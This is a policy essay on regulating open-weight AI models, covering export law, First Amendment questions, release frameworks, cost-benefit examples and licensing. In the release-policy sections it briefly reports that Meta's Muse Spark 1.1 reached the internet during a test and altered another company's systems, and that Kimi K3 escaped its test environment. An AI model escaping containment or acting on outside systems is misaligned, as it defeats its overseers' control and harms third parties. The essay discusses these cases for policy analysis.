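A ban on a model would take away a tool that security teams use to find flaws. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports that experts raised this objection to the American order of June 2026, because attackers could still use models of similar ability. Their objection would be weaker if no other model matched the banned one, since attackers would then lose a tool too.

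Private copies are the hardest to find. Police would need a reason to suspect someone before they could get a warrant, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says it is hard to track the spread and misuse of open models. Heavy penalties might deter some people. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in early 2025 would ban the import of all Chinese AI models, including open ones. But a ban on possession would probably deter researchers more than criminals, who already risk prison for their attacks. The ban would have no force in other countries unless their governments adopted it too.

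### Why export law leaves published weights alone

The imaginary order assumed a law that the United States does not have. Its main power over the spread of technology comes from export rules, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces. These rules cover information as well as goods. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's website explains that giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States may count as exporting it to that person's country.

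But the rules exempt anything "published". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.7 Published* counts unclassified technology or software as published once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on a public website is enough, so weights that anyone can download and share fall outside the rules. Without such an exemption, a professor might need an export licence to put a paper online, because someone in Iran could read it. Weights whose licence restricts who may share them could conceivably fail the test, but nobody seems to have tried to enforce this.

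The exemption excludes certain encryption software, as well as computer files that a 3D printer or similar machine can use directly to make a gun. The government added the gun exclusion in 2020, after years of litigation over files like those from Texas. It could probably write a similar exclusion for the weights of dangerous models, which are also files that a machine can use directly.

The Biden administration decided against this when it wrote its export rule of January 2025, which covered only the most powerful closed models. Companies would have needed a licence to send the weights of these models abroad, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* adds that the rule would have barred companies from sending the weights to the least trusted countries. Elsewhere, only companies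 based in the most trusted countries could have stored them, in data centres with strict security. A company that published the same weights would have faced none of these limits, because the rule kept the exemption. The department judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks at the time. The Trump administration began to rescind the rule two days before it was due to take effect, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*.

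A new rule for published weights would also fit badly with the export statute. Cremean (2025) explains in *AI Export Controls* that before controlling an emerging technology, officials must consider how far foreigners have developed it, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether those controls would limit its spread abroad. Chinese companies already publish strong models, American start-ups depend on open ones, and anyone abroad can copy a public file. Cremean concludes that controls on AI software would have limited effect.

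*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) says export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints". The imaginary order suggests these are chips, unpublished weights and perhaps cloud services.

Before a company publishes a model's weights, the Commerce Department can send it an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the department probably used one against Anthropic in June. Nobody knows whether such a letter could lawfully stop a company from publishing weights, because publication would itself take them outside the export rules.

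The department's authority over cloud services is also uncertain. Rozenshtein points out that export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend those controls to remote use of controlled technology. If the bill became law, officials could do more to stop foreigners from renting controlled American chips to run a model, even a public one.

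### Are weights speech?

An American developer that received the order would probably sue and argue that the First Amendment protects its right to publish. Courts considered a similar argument in the 1990s, when the government treated encryption software as a munition.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. Four years later an appeals court ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority held that programmers use source code to exchange ideas. It found the licensing rules to be an unlawful "prior restraint", a requirement to get official permission before speaking, because officials could refuse a licence for almost any reason and applicants could not get a proper review in court. The majority stressed that it was not ruling on all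 software. The court then withdrew the ruling so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the dispute ended without a final answer.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course. In his case, another appeals court agreed in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but said judges must also consider what the code can do. It sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the licensing rules were lawful. Supporters of open models often cite the two cases to show that code is speech. They are right about source code, but neither case created a right to publish any program.

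*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights mostly instruct a machine. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, 2024) adds that no human writes the weights or can read them. The Supreme Court treats conduct as expressive if someone intends to convey a particular message and an audience would probably understand it. Publishing a file of weights seems to fail both parts of this test. Salib and colleagues compare limits on releasing dangerous models to a ban on fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it stops protesters from burning effigies.

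Salib and colleagues accept that the First Amendment sets some limits. A state could not forbid AI systems to criticise the government, and a safety test that officials designed to be impossible to pass might also be unconstitutional. If weights have some expressive content, they expect judges to apply "intermediate scrutiny". A rule passes this test if it serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech and restricts no more speech than that purpose requires. In 2001 an appeals court used this test to uphold an order against a magazine that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs.

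Another article in Lawfare, a legal website, argues that language models are themselves a form of "pure speech" because they model expressive activity. Any government restriction on them would then have to pass strict scrutiny, the hardest test in American constitutional law. The article admits that this is contestable. The argument is more persuasive for what models write than for the models themselves, which are files of numbers.

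Readers also have rights, which matters if the developer is in China. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans file a request before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Someone who wanted to download Kimi could cite that case, but the government could respond with a January 2025 decision upholding a law that barred app stores and hosting companies from carrying TikTok while its Chinese owner controlled it.

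In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) also finds it unclear whether weights are speech, but wants any licensing system for them to include First Amendment protections. This seems sensible, because the protections would burden the government fairly little if weights turned out not to be speech, and could keep courts from striking down the system if they were.

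An earlier case about film censorship in Maryland shows what such protections could involve. The Supreme Court ruled that the censor had to decide quickly, go to court to block a film and prove its case there. Under similar rules, the government might get 30 days to test the imaginary model. It would then have to convince a judge that the model was dangerous or let the company publish it. A needless delay would set the company back a month, while a mistaken release would be permanent. Judges might struggle to assess secret evidence about hacking, but they would at least have a standard to apply. Rozenshtein calls the June order against Anthropic a "standardless export letter".

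### Encryption and uranium

The encryption disputes also show how easily software spreads. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, which let ordinary people encrypt their email. It soon spread abroad over the internet, and prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years before dropping the case in 1996. That year the government moved encryption software from its weapons list to its list of commercial goods, but did not apply its usual rules on publication to it, as the Code of Federal Regulations (2001) records. The export restrictions did not cover printed books, so in 1997 volunteers in Europe legally rebuilt a newer version of PGP by scanning its printed source code.

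The controls had more effect on ordinary companies. Web browsers for foreign customers used short, 40-bit keys, and in 1995 a French researcher broke one in eight days with idle computers. The government relaxed most of the rules in January 2000, and that October it removed a 30-day wait for exports to the European Union and eight other countries, according to the Federal Register (2000). But much software still supported the weak encryption, and in 2015 researchers discovered that attackers could trick many websites into using it. The restrictions were therefore still harming lawful users fifteen years after the government had relaxed most of them.

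Governments have had more success limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, which only nine countries possess, but secrecy is only part of the reason. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few newly qualified physicists to design a bomb from public information, and within three years they had a credible design. In 1979 a judge temporarily stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how hydrogen bombs work. The government abandoned the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

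A nuclear bomb design is little use without the material to build it. International inspectors assume that a bomb takes about 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. Extracting that much would take more than three tonnes of natural uranium even with a perfect process, and enrichment plants are expensive and hard to hide.

| | Encryption software | Nuclear weapons | Open models |
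|---|---|---|---|
| What is scarce? | Very little once someone has written the program | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Chips, first for training and then for running the model |
| What can people copy? | The whole program | The design, but not the material | The weights, but not the chips |
| What does a user need? | An ordinary computer | An industrial programme | Anything from a laptop to several servers |

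Building a frontier model, like building a nuclear weapon, takes scarce equipment in large buildings. Most of the similarity ends when the model is published, because its weights can be copied and enriched uranium can't. Anyone with a copy gets the full benefit of the training. The only scarce thing left is the hardware needed to run the model, and people are learning to run models on less of it.

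Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to AKE Group's *China* (2026). Compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, about 44 times the memory of a 32-gigabyte gaming card. If developers can halve the size of an equally capable model every six months, it will fit on one card after about five and a half halvings, or 33 months. Chaojun Xiao and colleagues at Tsinghua University estimated in 2025 that the size halves every three and a half months, which would shorten the wait to 19 months. But they measured ability with benchmarks, which tend to overstate the ability of small models, so the slower rate may be the safer guess.

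Small open models therefore already resemble encryption software. The largest still resemble nuclear weapons to some extent, because most users depend on somebody else's data centre, but that dependence will probably last only a few years at any given level of ability. Encryption mostly protects the people who use it, so governments could tolerate losing the argument over it. But losing control of a model that helped people build biological weapons would be much more dangerous, and the failure of the encryption rules is not a good reason to give up on controlling such a model before release.

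### Where would the users go?

Opponents argue that restrictions would drive people towards models that Washington likes even less. A more recent article in Just Security argues that most governments, universities and start-ups cannot afford to build a frontier model or depend entirely on expensive closed ones, so they would build on Chinese models if American developers stopped publishing theirs. Sharma compares Huawei's strategy in telecoms with China's approach to AI, in which a company gives away the weights, sells the products around them and benefits from customers' dependence. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* warns that broad controls could also leave officials knowing less about where models are going.

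This argument is strong when a good foreign substitute exists, as one usually does now. It is weaker for a model far better than any other open one, because users would have no equivalent to switch to until a competitor caught up.

Restrictions could also push criminals from hosts that watch for abuse to places where nobody does. Suppose that 1,000 people misuse a model through American hosts, which detect and permanently ban 30% of them, leaving 700. If an order shuts down the service and everyone who moves abroad or to a private machine escapes detection, misuse falls only if more than 300 of the 1,000 give up. If the hosts were catching 5%, the order would reduce misuse if more than 50 gave up. The risk of displacement is therefore a stronger argument against restrictions when hosts catch more of the abuse.

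Supporters of restrictions can reply that even an imperfect order gives people time to prepare. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post from August 2026, argues that if closed models were safe and open ones were not, the closed models could use their lead to warn people and help them prepare. But its author is neutral about open weights and would rather wait than put political effort into a ban now, so someone can value the extra time without supporting an order.

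An order could also reduce the scale of misuse. In the British hacking tests, each attempt on a simulated network could use up to 100 million tokens. A private machine that handled 1,000 tokens a second, including text it had to reread, would need about 28 hours for an attempt of that length. A criminal with access to a large cloud service could make hundreds of attempts at once.

That benefit disappears if foreign hosts take the customers. The United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power, so an order that both enforced would leave customers few large data centres elsewhere. To agree on one, each government would have to restrict its own country's models as well as the other's.

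## When should a capable model be released openly?

Most models are safe enough to publish immediately. For the few that could cause serious additional harm, it is usually best to hold back the weights while defenders use the model to prepare. Proposals for handling these releases differ on who decides which models are dangerous, what evidence the decision requires, and what happens to a developer that publishes anyway.

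### Who decides, and what if a developer refuses?

Under the most permissive proposal, developers could publish what they like and would be punished only if harm followed. Nvidia, Microsoft and the other signatories of July's industry letter favour "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes that companies distributing open models commercially should share legal responsibility for foreseeable harm, modelled on the EU's revised product liability rules. This could work for moderate harms that victims can trace. But a developer worth $2 billion could pay for only 0.02% of the damage from a $10 trillion pandemic, so the threat of a lawsuit would not make it careful enough.

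*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, proposes a tiered system in which a model's openness would depend on its tested risk. Government AI safety institutes would develop the risk thresholds with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Most models would remain free to download. The weights of a more dangerous model might go only to verified researchers, while others could experiment with it on machines its developer controls. Some models might be too dangerous for either kind of access.

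Özcan and colleagues want common thresholds because each company now applies its own. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published an update of R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure knowledge of weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous than Claude Opus 4, but outsiders had no common test to check this.

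Even if a developer gives the weights only to vetted researchers, one careless or dishonest person can release them to everyone. If, for illustration, 200 researchers each had an independent 1% chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak would be 87%. The first Llama leaked soon after Meta gave it to approved researchers.

*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the American start-up Thinking Machines, proposes widening access to a model in stages before releasing its weights. A few defenders would use the model over the internet first, followed by the public under monitoring. Customers could also fine-tune it on the company's servers, where the company could still cut them off. Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in this idea, since it sells such a service, but it is a sensible halfway point because it gives researchers much of what they want from the weights. The company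 admits it has not yet worked out what evidence should justify each step, or how to measure whether defenders are ready.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving the leading American laboratories a "safe harbour" from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, if they release capable open models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. The laboratories want the protection so that they can work together against theft and distillation. It could be valuable. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 but used only released ones, possibly because they feared regulators' attention, according to an article in Lawfare. But the deal would not restrain a developer that did not seek the protection.

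Government review would be the strictest approach. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, objects to the reported exemption of open models from the American review. Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a test and altered another company's systems. MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting version 1.2 from the same tests just because Meta planned to publish its weights. Any model that failed would be illegal, and officials would enforce the ban through cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face.

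The case for testing open and closed models equally is convincing. MacCarthy's answer to the objection that users can remove an open model's safeguards is less persuasive: people can do this to closed models too. A better answer is that officials should test the open model with its safeguards already removed.

| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | If a developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
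| Open by default, with penalties | The developer | Harm that has already happened | It may have to pay damages |
| Tiers based on risk | The developer, using common thresholds | Tests of dangerous abilities | Nothing, until a government makes the tiers law |
| Release after a delay | The developer | Misuse in earlier stages and defenders' readiness | Nothing, unless a law requires the delay |
| Vetted researchers only | The developer or an access committee | Each applicant's identity and purpose | Nothing, unless a law forbids wider release |
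| Antitrust safe harbour | Independent evaluators | Risk evaluations | It goes without the legal protection |
| Government review | The government | Safety tests before release | The government bans the model from its market |

### The framework of November 2026

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* turns the idea of tiers into a procedure. It comes from Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models and so has an interest in rules it can meet. They intend it only for open models near the frontier. A developer goes through six stages:

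1. Identify how the release could cause harm. This includes accidents, since a flaw in one popular model can spread to every product built on it.
2. Set thresholds. "Red lines" are unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" are early warnings. The developer considers where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do without safeguards, and how well society could withstand the harm.
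3. Analyse the model. The developer tries to make it dangerous through fine-tuning and other changes, then compares the result with closed models and existing tools. Any major change to the model calls for new tests.
4. Put the model in a zone. The developer publishes a green model, restricts or stages the release of a yellow one, and suspends the release of a red one.
5. Reduce the risk, mainly with measures that still work after publication, such as filtering the training data.
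6. Assign responsibility. The developer sets up internal oversight and gives outside auditors full access. Companies that host or adapt the model need procedures of their own.

Open models differ most from closed ones in their thresholds. Concordia and Z.ai want an open model to count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because the developer loses control over its users and safeguards once it is published.

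They ask developers for an overall judgement rather than putting a number on that level. Society's ability to cope is an especially hard criterion to apply, because the same model might be acceptable in a country with good computer security and too dangerous in one without it, and publishing the model makes it available in both.

Concordia and Z.ai give GLM-5.3 as their example of a staged release. Z.ai widened access after the early trial with security partners, then published the weights once it had finished its safety evaluations. They do not say which zone a model so good at hacking belonged in, so it is hard to tell whether their procedure would restrain a developer that wanted to publish.

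They also leave out the danger of people losing control of an AI system, because they know of no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. This seems too quick. MacCarthy cites cybersecurity researchers who reported that Kimi K3 had escaped its test environment. Closed models have done the same, but their developers can at least switch off the copies they run.

### A release decision in numbers

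An example with invented numbers shows when delaying release is worthwhile. A developer has a model that better ones will replace in 24 months. Publishing the weights would bring users $60 million a month more in benefits than a closed version would, but it would also increase the risk of a cyberattack costing $5 billion. Defenders need six months with the model to prepare. Until then, publication would add 2 percentage points to the monthly chance of an attack, an expected harm of $100 million a month. Afterwards it would add 0.4 points, or $20 million a month.

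If the developer publishes now, users gain $60 million a month for 24 months, or $1,440 million. The expected harm is $100 million a month for the first six months and $20 million a month for the next 18, or $960 million in total, which leaves a net benefit of $480 million. If the developer gives defenders early access and publishes after six months, users gain $60 million a month for the remaining 18 months and the expected harm is $20 million a month, which leaves a net benefit of $720 million.

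Now suppose a comparable model is already public. Attackers gain little from a second one, so the added harm falls to a tenth. But users gain less too, say $15 million a month.

| Decision | Net benefit if no comparable model is public | Net benefit if one already is |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | $480 million | $264 million |
| Publish after six months | $720 million | $234 million |
| Publish after twelve months | $480 million | $156 million |
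| Never publish | 0 | 0 |

If no comparable model is available, each of the first six months of waiting costs users $60 million and avoids $100 million of harm. If one is available, a month's wait costs $15 million and avoids only $10 million of harm, so the developer should publish at once. Thinking Machines used similar reasoning when it released its Inkling models. The company, whose tests included hostile fine-tuning, and four outside organisations found no material risk beyond that of existing open models, though small additions to risk can still accumulate.

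A delay helps only if defenders use it. If defenders get no early access, they still need six months after publication, and the net benefit of waiting six months falls from $720 million to $240 million, which is worse than publishing immediately.

### When a rare disaster dominates

The example leaves out very unlikely but very large disasters. Suppose publication also adds some chance of an engineered pandemic that costs $10 trillion. The best plan in the table gains $720 million, so a probability of about 1 in 14,000 would cancel the gain. Publishing is still worthwhile if the probability is 1 in 100,000, but not if it is 1 in 1,000, which makes the expected loss $10 billion.

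No existing test can tell these probabilities apart. Even if researchers could safely repeat the situation, they would need about 42,000 trials without a disaster to be 95% confident that the probability was below 1 in 14,000. Two careful experts could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether to release the model.

Supporters of release can reply that an open model might help someone develop a vaccine, a benefit as hard to measure as the risk. But publication cannot be undone, so a developer that waits keeps both options open. This favours waiting when biologists have specific reasons to think a model would help someone make a weapon and further tests could settle the question. It is a poor reason to withhold every model, because people can imagine a tiny chance of disaster from almost any technology.

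### Developers abroad

Suppose that, in the example, a foreign rival will publish a comparable model in three months. Waiting is still worthwhile for those three months, but after that the developer should publish. Tiers, delays and vetted access are therefore useful only until the least careful capable developer releases a comparable model. Penalties may also fail to reach a foreign start-up that owns nothing a court can seize, although the court could reach local companies that host its model.

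The antitrust deal does not depend on Chinese compliance, since it is meant to attract users to American models. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) goes further, proposing that the American government promise tens of billions of dollars to domestic developers and pay only when they deliver open models that meet safety and performance criteria. Either plan could give honest users a safer choice, but criminals would still pick the model most useful for crime.

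MacCarthy would make safety tests a condition of access to the American market and seek an agreement with China. The threat of losing that access has limited force, because a Chinese developer earns nothing directly when an American downloads its model for free. There is some hope for an agreement, since a Chinese developer helped write the November framework and Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks China has its own reasons to cooperate against AI-designed biological weapons.

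### The cost of testing

Few developers of open models test them thoroughly. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) proposed four evaluation practices and reviewed 37 model families released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none. Cost is unlikely to be the only reason, because companies as rich as Alibaba and Google release open models.

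Tiered requirements can spare small developers most of the expense. Concordia and Z.ai recommend only light checks for models well below the frontier, and Amodei supports exempting less capable models from mandatory tests. A small firm that adapts a powerful model is a harder case. Under the EU's code of practice, the firm takes on a developer's duties if it significantly changes the model's abilities or risks.

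Regulators can also choose cheaper tests. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) applies the principle that when two tests are equally effective, the law should require the less burdensome one. Researchers would first have to document how well their tests work and what they cost. Under MacCarthy's plan, a government could run and pay for the tests itself.

Other proposals also have drawbacks. Vetting researchers and monitoring a staged release take staff and computers, and a lawsuit that a large company would survive could bankrupt a start-up. The antitrust deal mainly suits large laboratories, which have the most to gain from cooperating with each other.

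### What testers miss

Any decision based on tests can go wrong if later fine-tuning reveals abilities the testers missed. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine and, in METR's view, at least partly addressed the six most urgent. One of those six concerned a test of laboratory protocols, the only one of four biology tests on which models had not exceeded the baseline. OpenAI's conclusion therefore depended heavily on that test, which METR helped to get checked.

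Developers can leave a margin for error. If attackers can eventually raise a model's score a quarter above what testers achieved, a developer that considers a score of 60% dangerous should withhold any model that scores 48% or more in testing. Nobody knows how large the margin should be, because methods of hostile fine-tuning keep improving.

A staged release helps if it includes a monitored fine-tuning service, because the developer can see some of what users achieve before publishing the weights. Vetted researchers can also keep looking for hidden abilities while the weights stay private. The antitrust deal and government review give no further chance to withhold a model once it has passed and its weights are public, although a government could still order hosts to remove it. Penalties don't require anyone to predict the harm, but they apply only after it has happened.

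### Model cards, use policies and licences

Developers also try to influence later users through model cards, licences, and use policies that list forbidden uses. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. Nearly all (99.6%) had a model card, but only 21.2% had a use policy, and 61.4% came with a permissive licence. More popular models were no better documented.

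Even a developer that has a use policy may struggle to enforce it. A permissive licence conflicts with a separate list of bans, and users may never have seen that list. Qwen's model cards, for example, don't mention Alibaba's usage policy. American courts are reluctant to enforce terms that a website merely links to. Copyright may not protect the weights any more than it protects a model's answers.

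Restrictions also become less visible as people modify models. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) traced family trees among 2.14 million models on Hugging Face, checking 133,812 descendants of 1,916 models that had visible ethical restrictions. The share that still showed such restrictions halved every 1.31 steps, where a step is a change such as fine-tuning, compression or merging. At that rate, 59% of descendants still show restrictions after one step and 20% after three. By the seventh step, the public record was too incomplete or ambiguous to determine which rules applied to 91% of models.

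Software packages did not show the same collapse. The strictness of their licences fell over the first two steps and then levelled off. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to each package's explicit, machine-readable list of the other packages it depends on.

They also simulated remedies. A rule that unlabelled models inherit their ancestors' terms made no difference when the website enforced it for fewer than half of those models, partly because many had no labelled ancestor. Requiring every model to declare its terms, with "restricted" as the default, worked better. At 75% enforcement, it extended the traceable range from seven steps to about twenty on average. But some of that gain is artificial, because a default label makes a model's status look clear even when nobody knows what its original developer intended.

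Better labels would help a hospital find out whether it may use a model, but they would do little to stop people who ignore the rules. Casper and colleagues point out that hosting sites already struggle to find and remove models that violate their policies.
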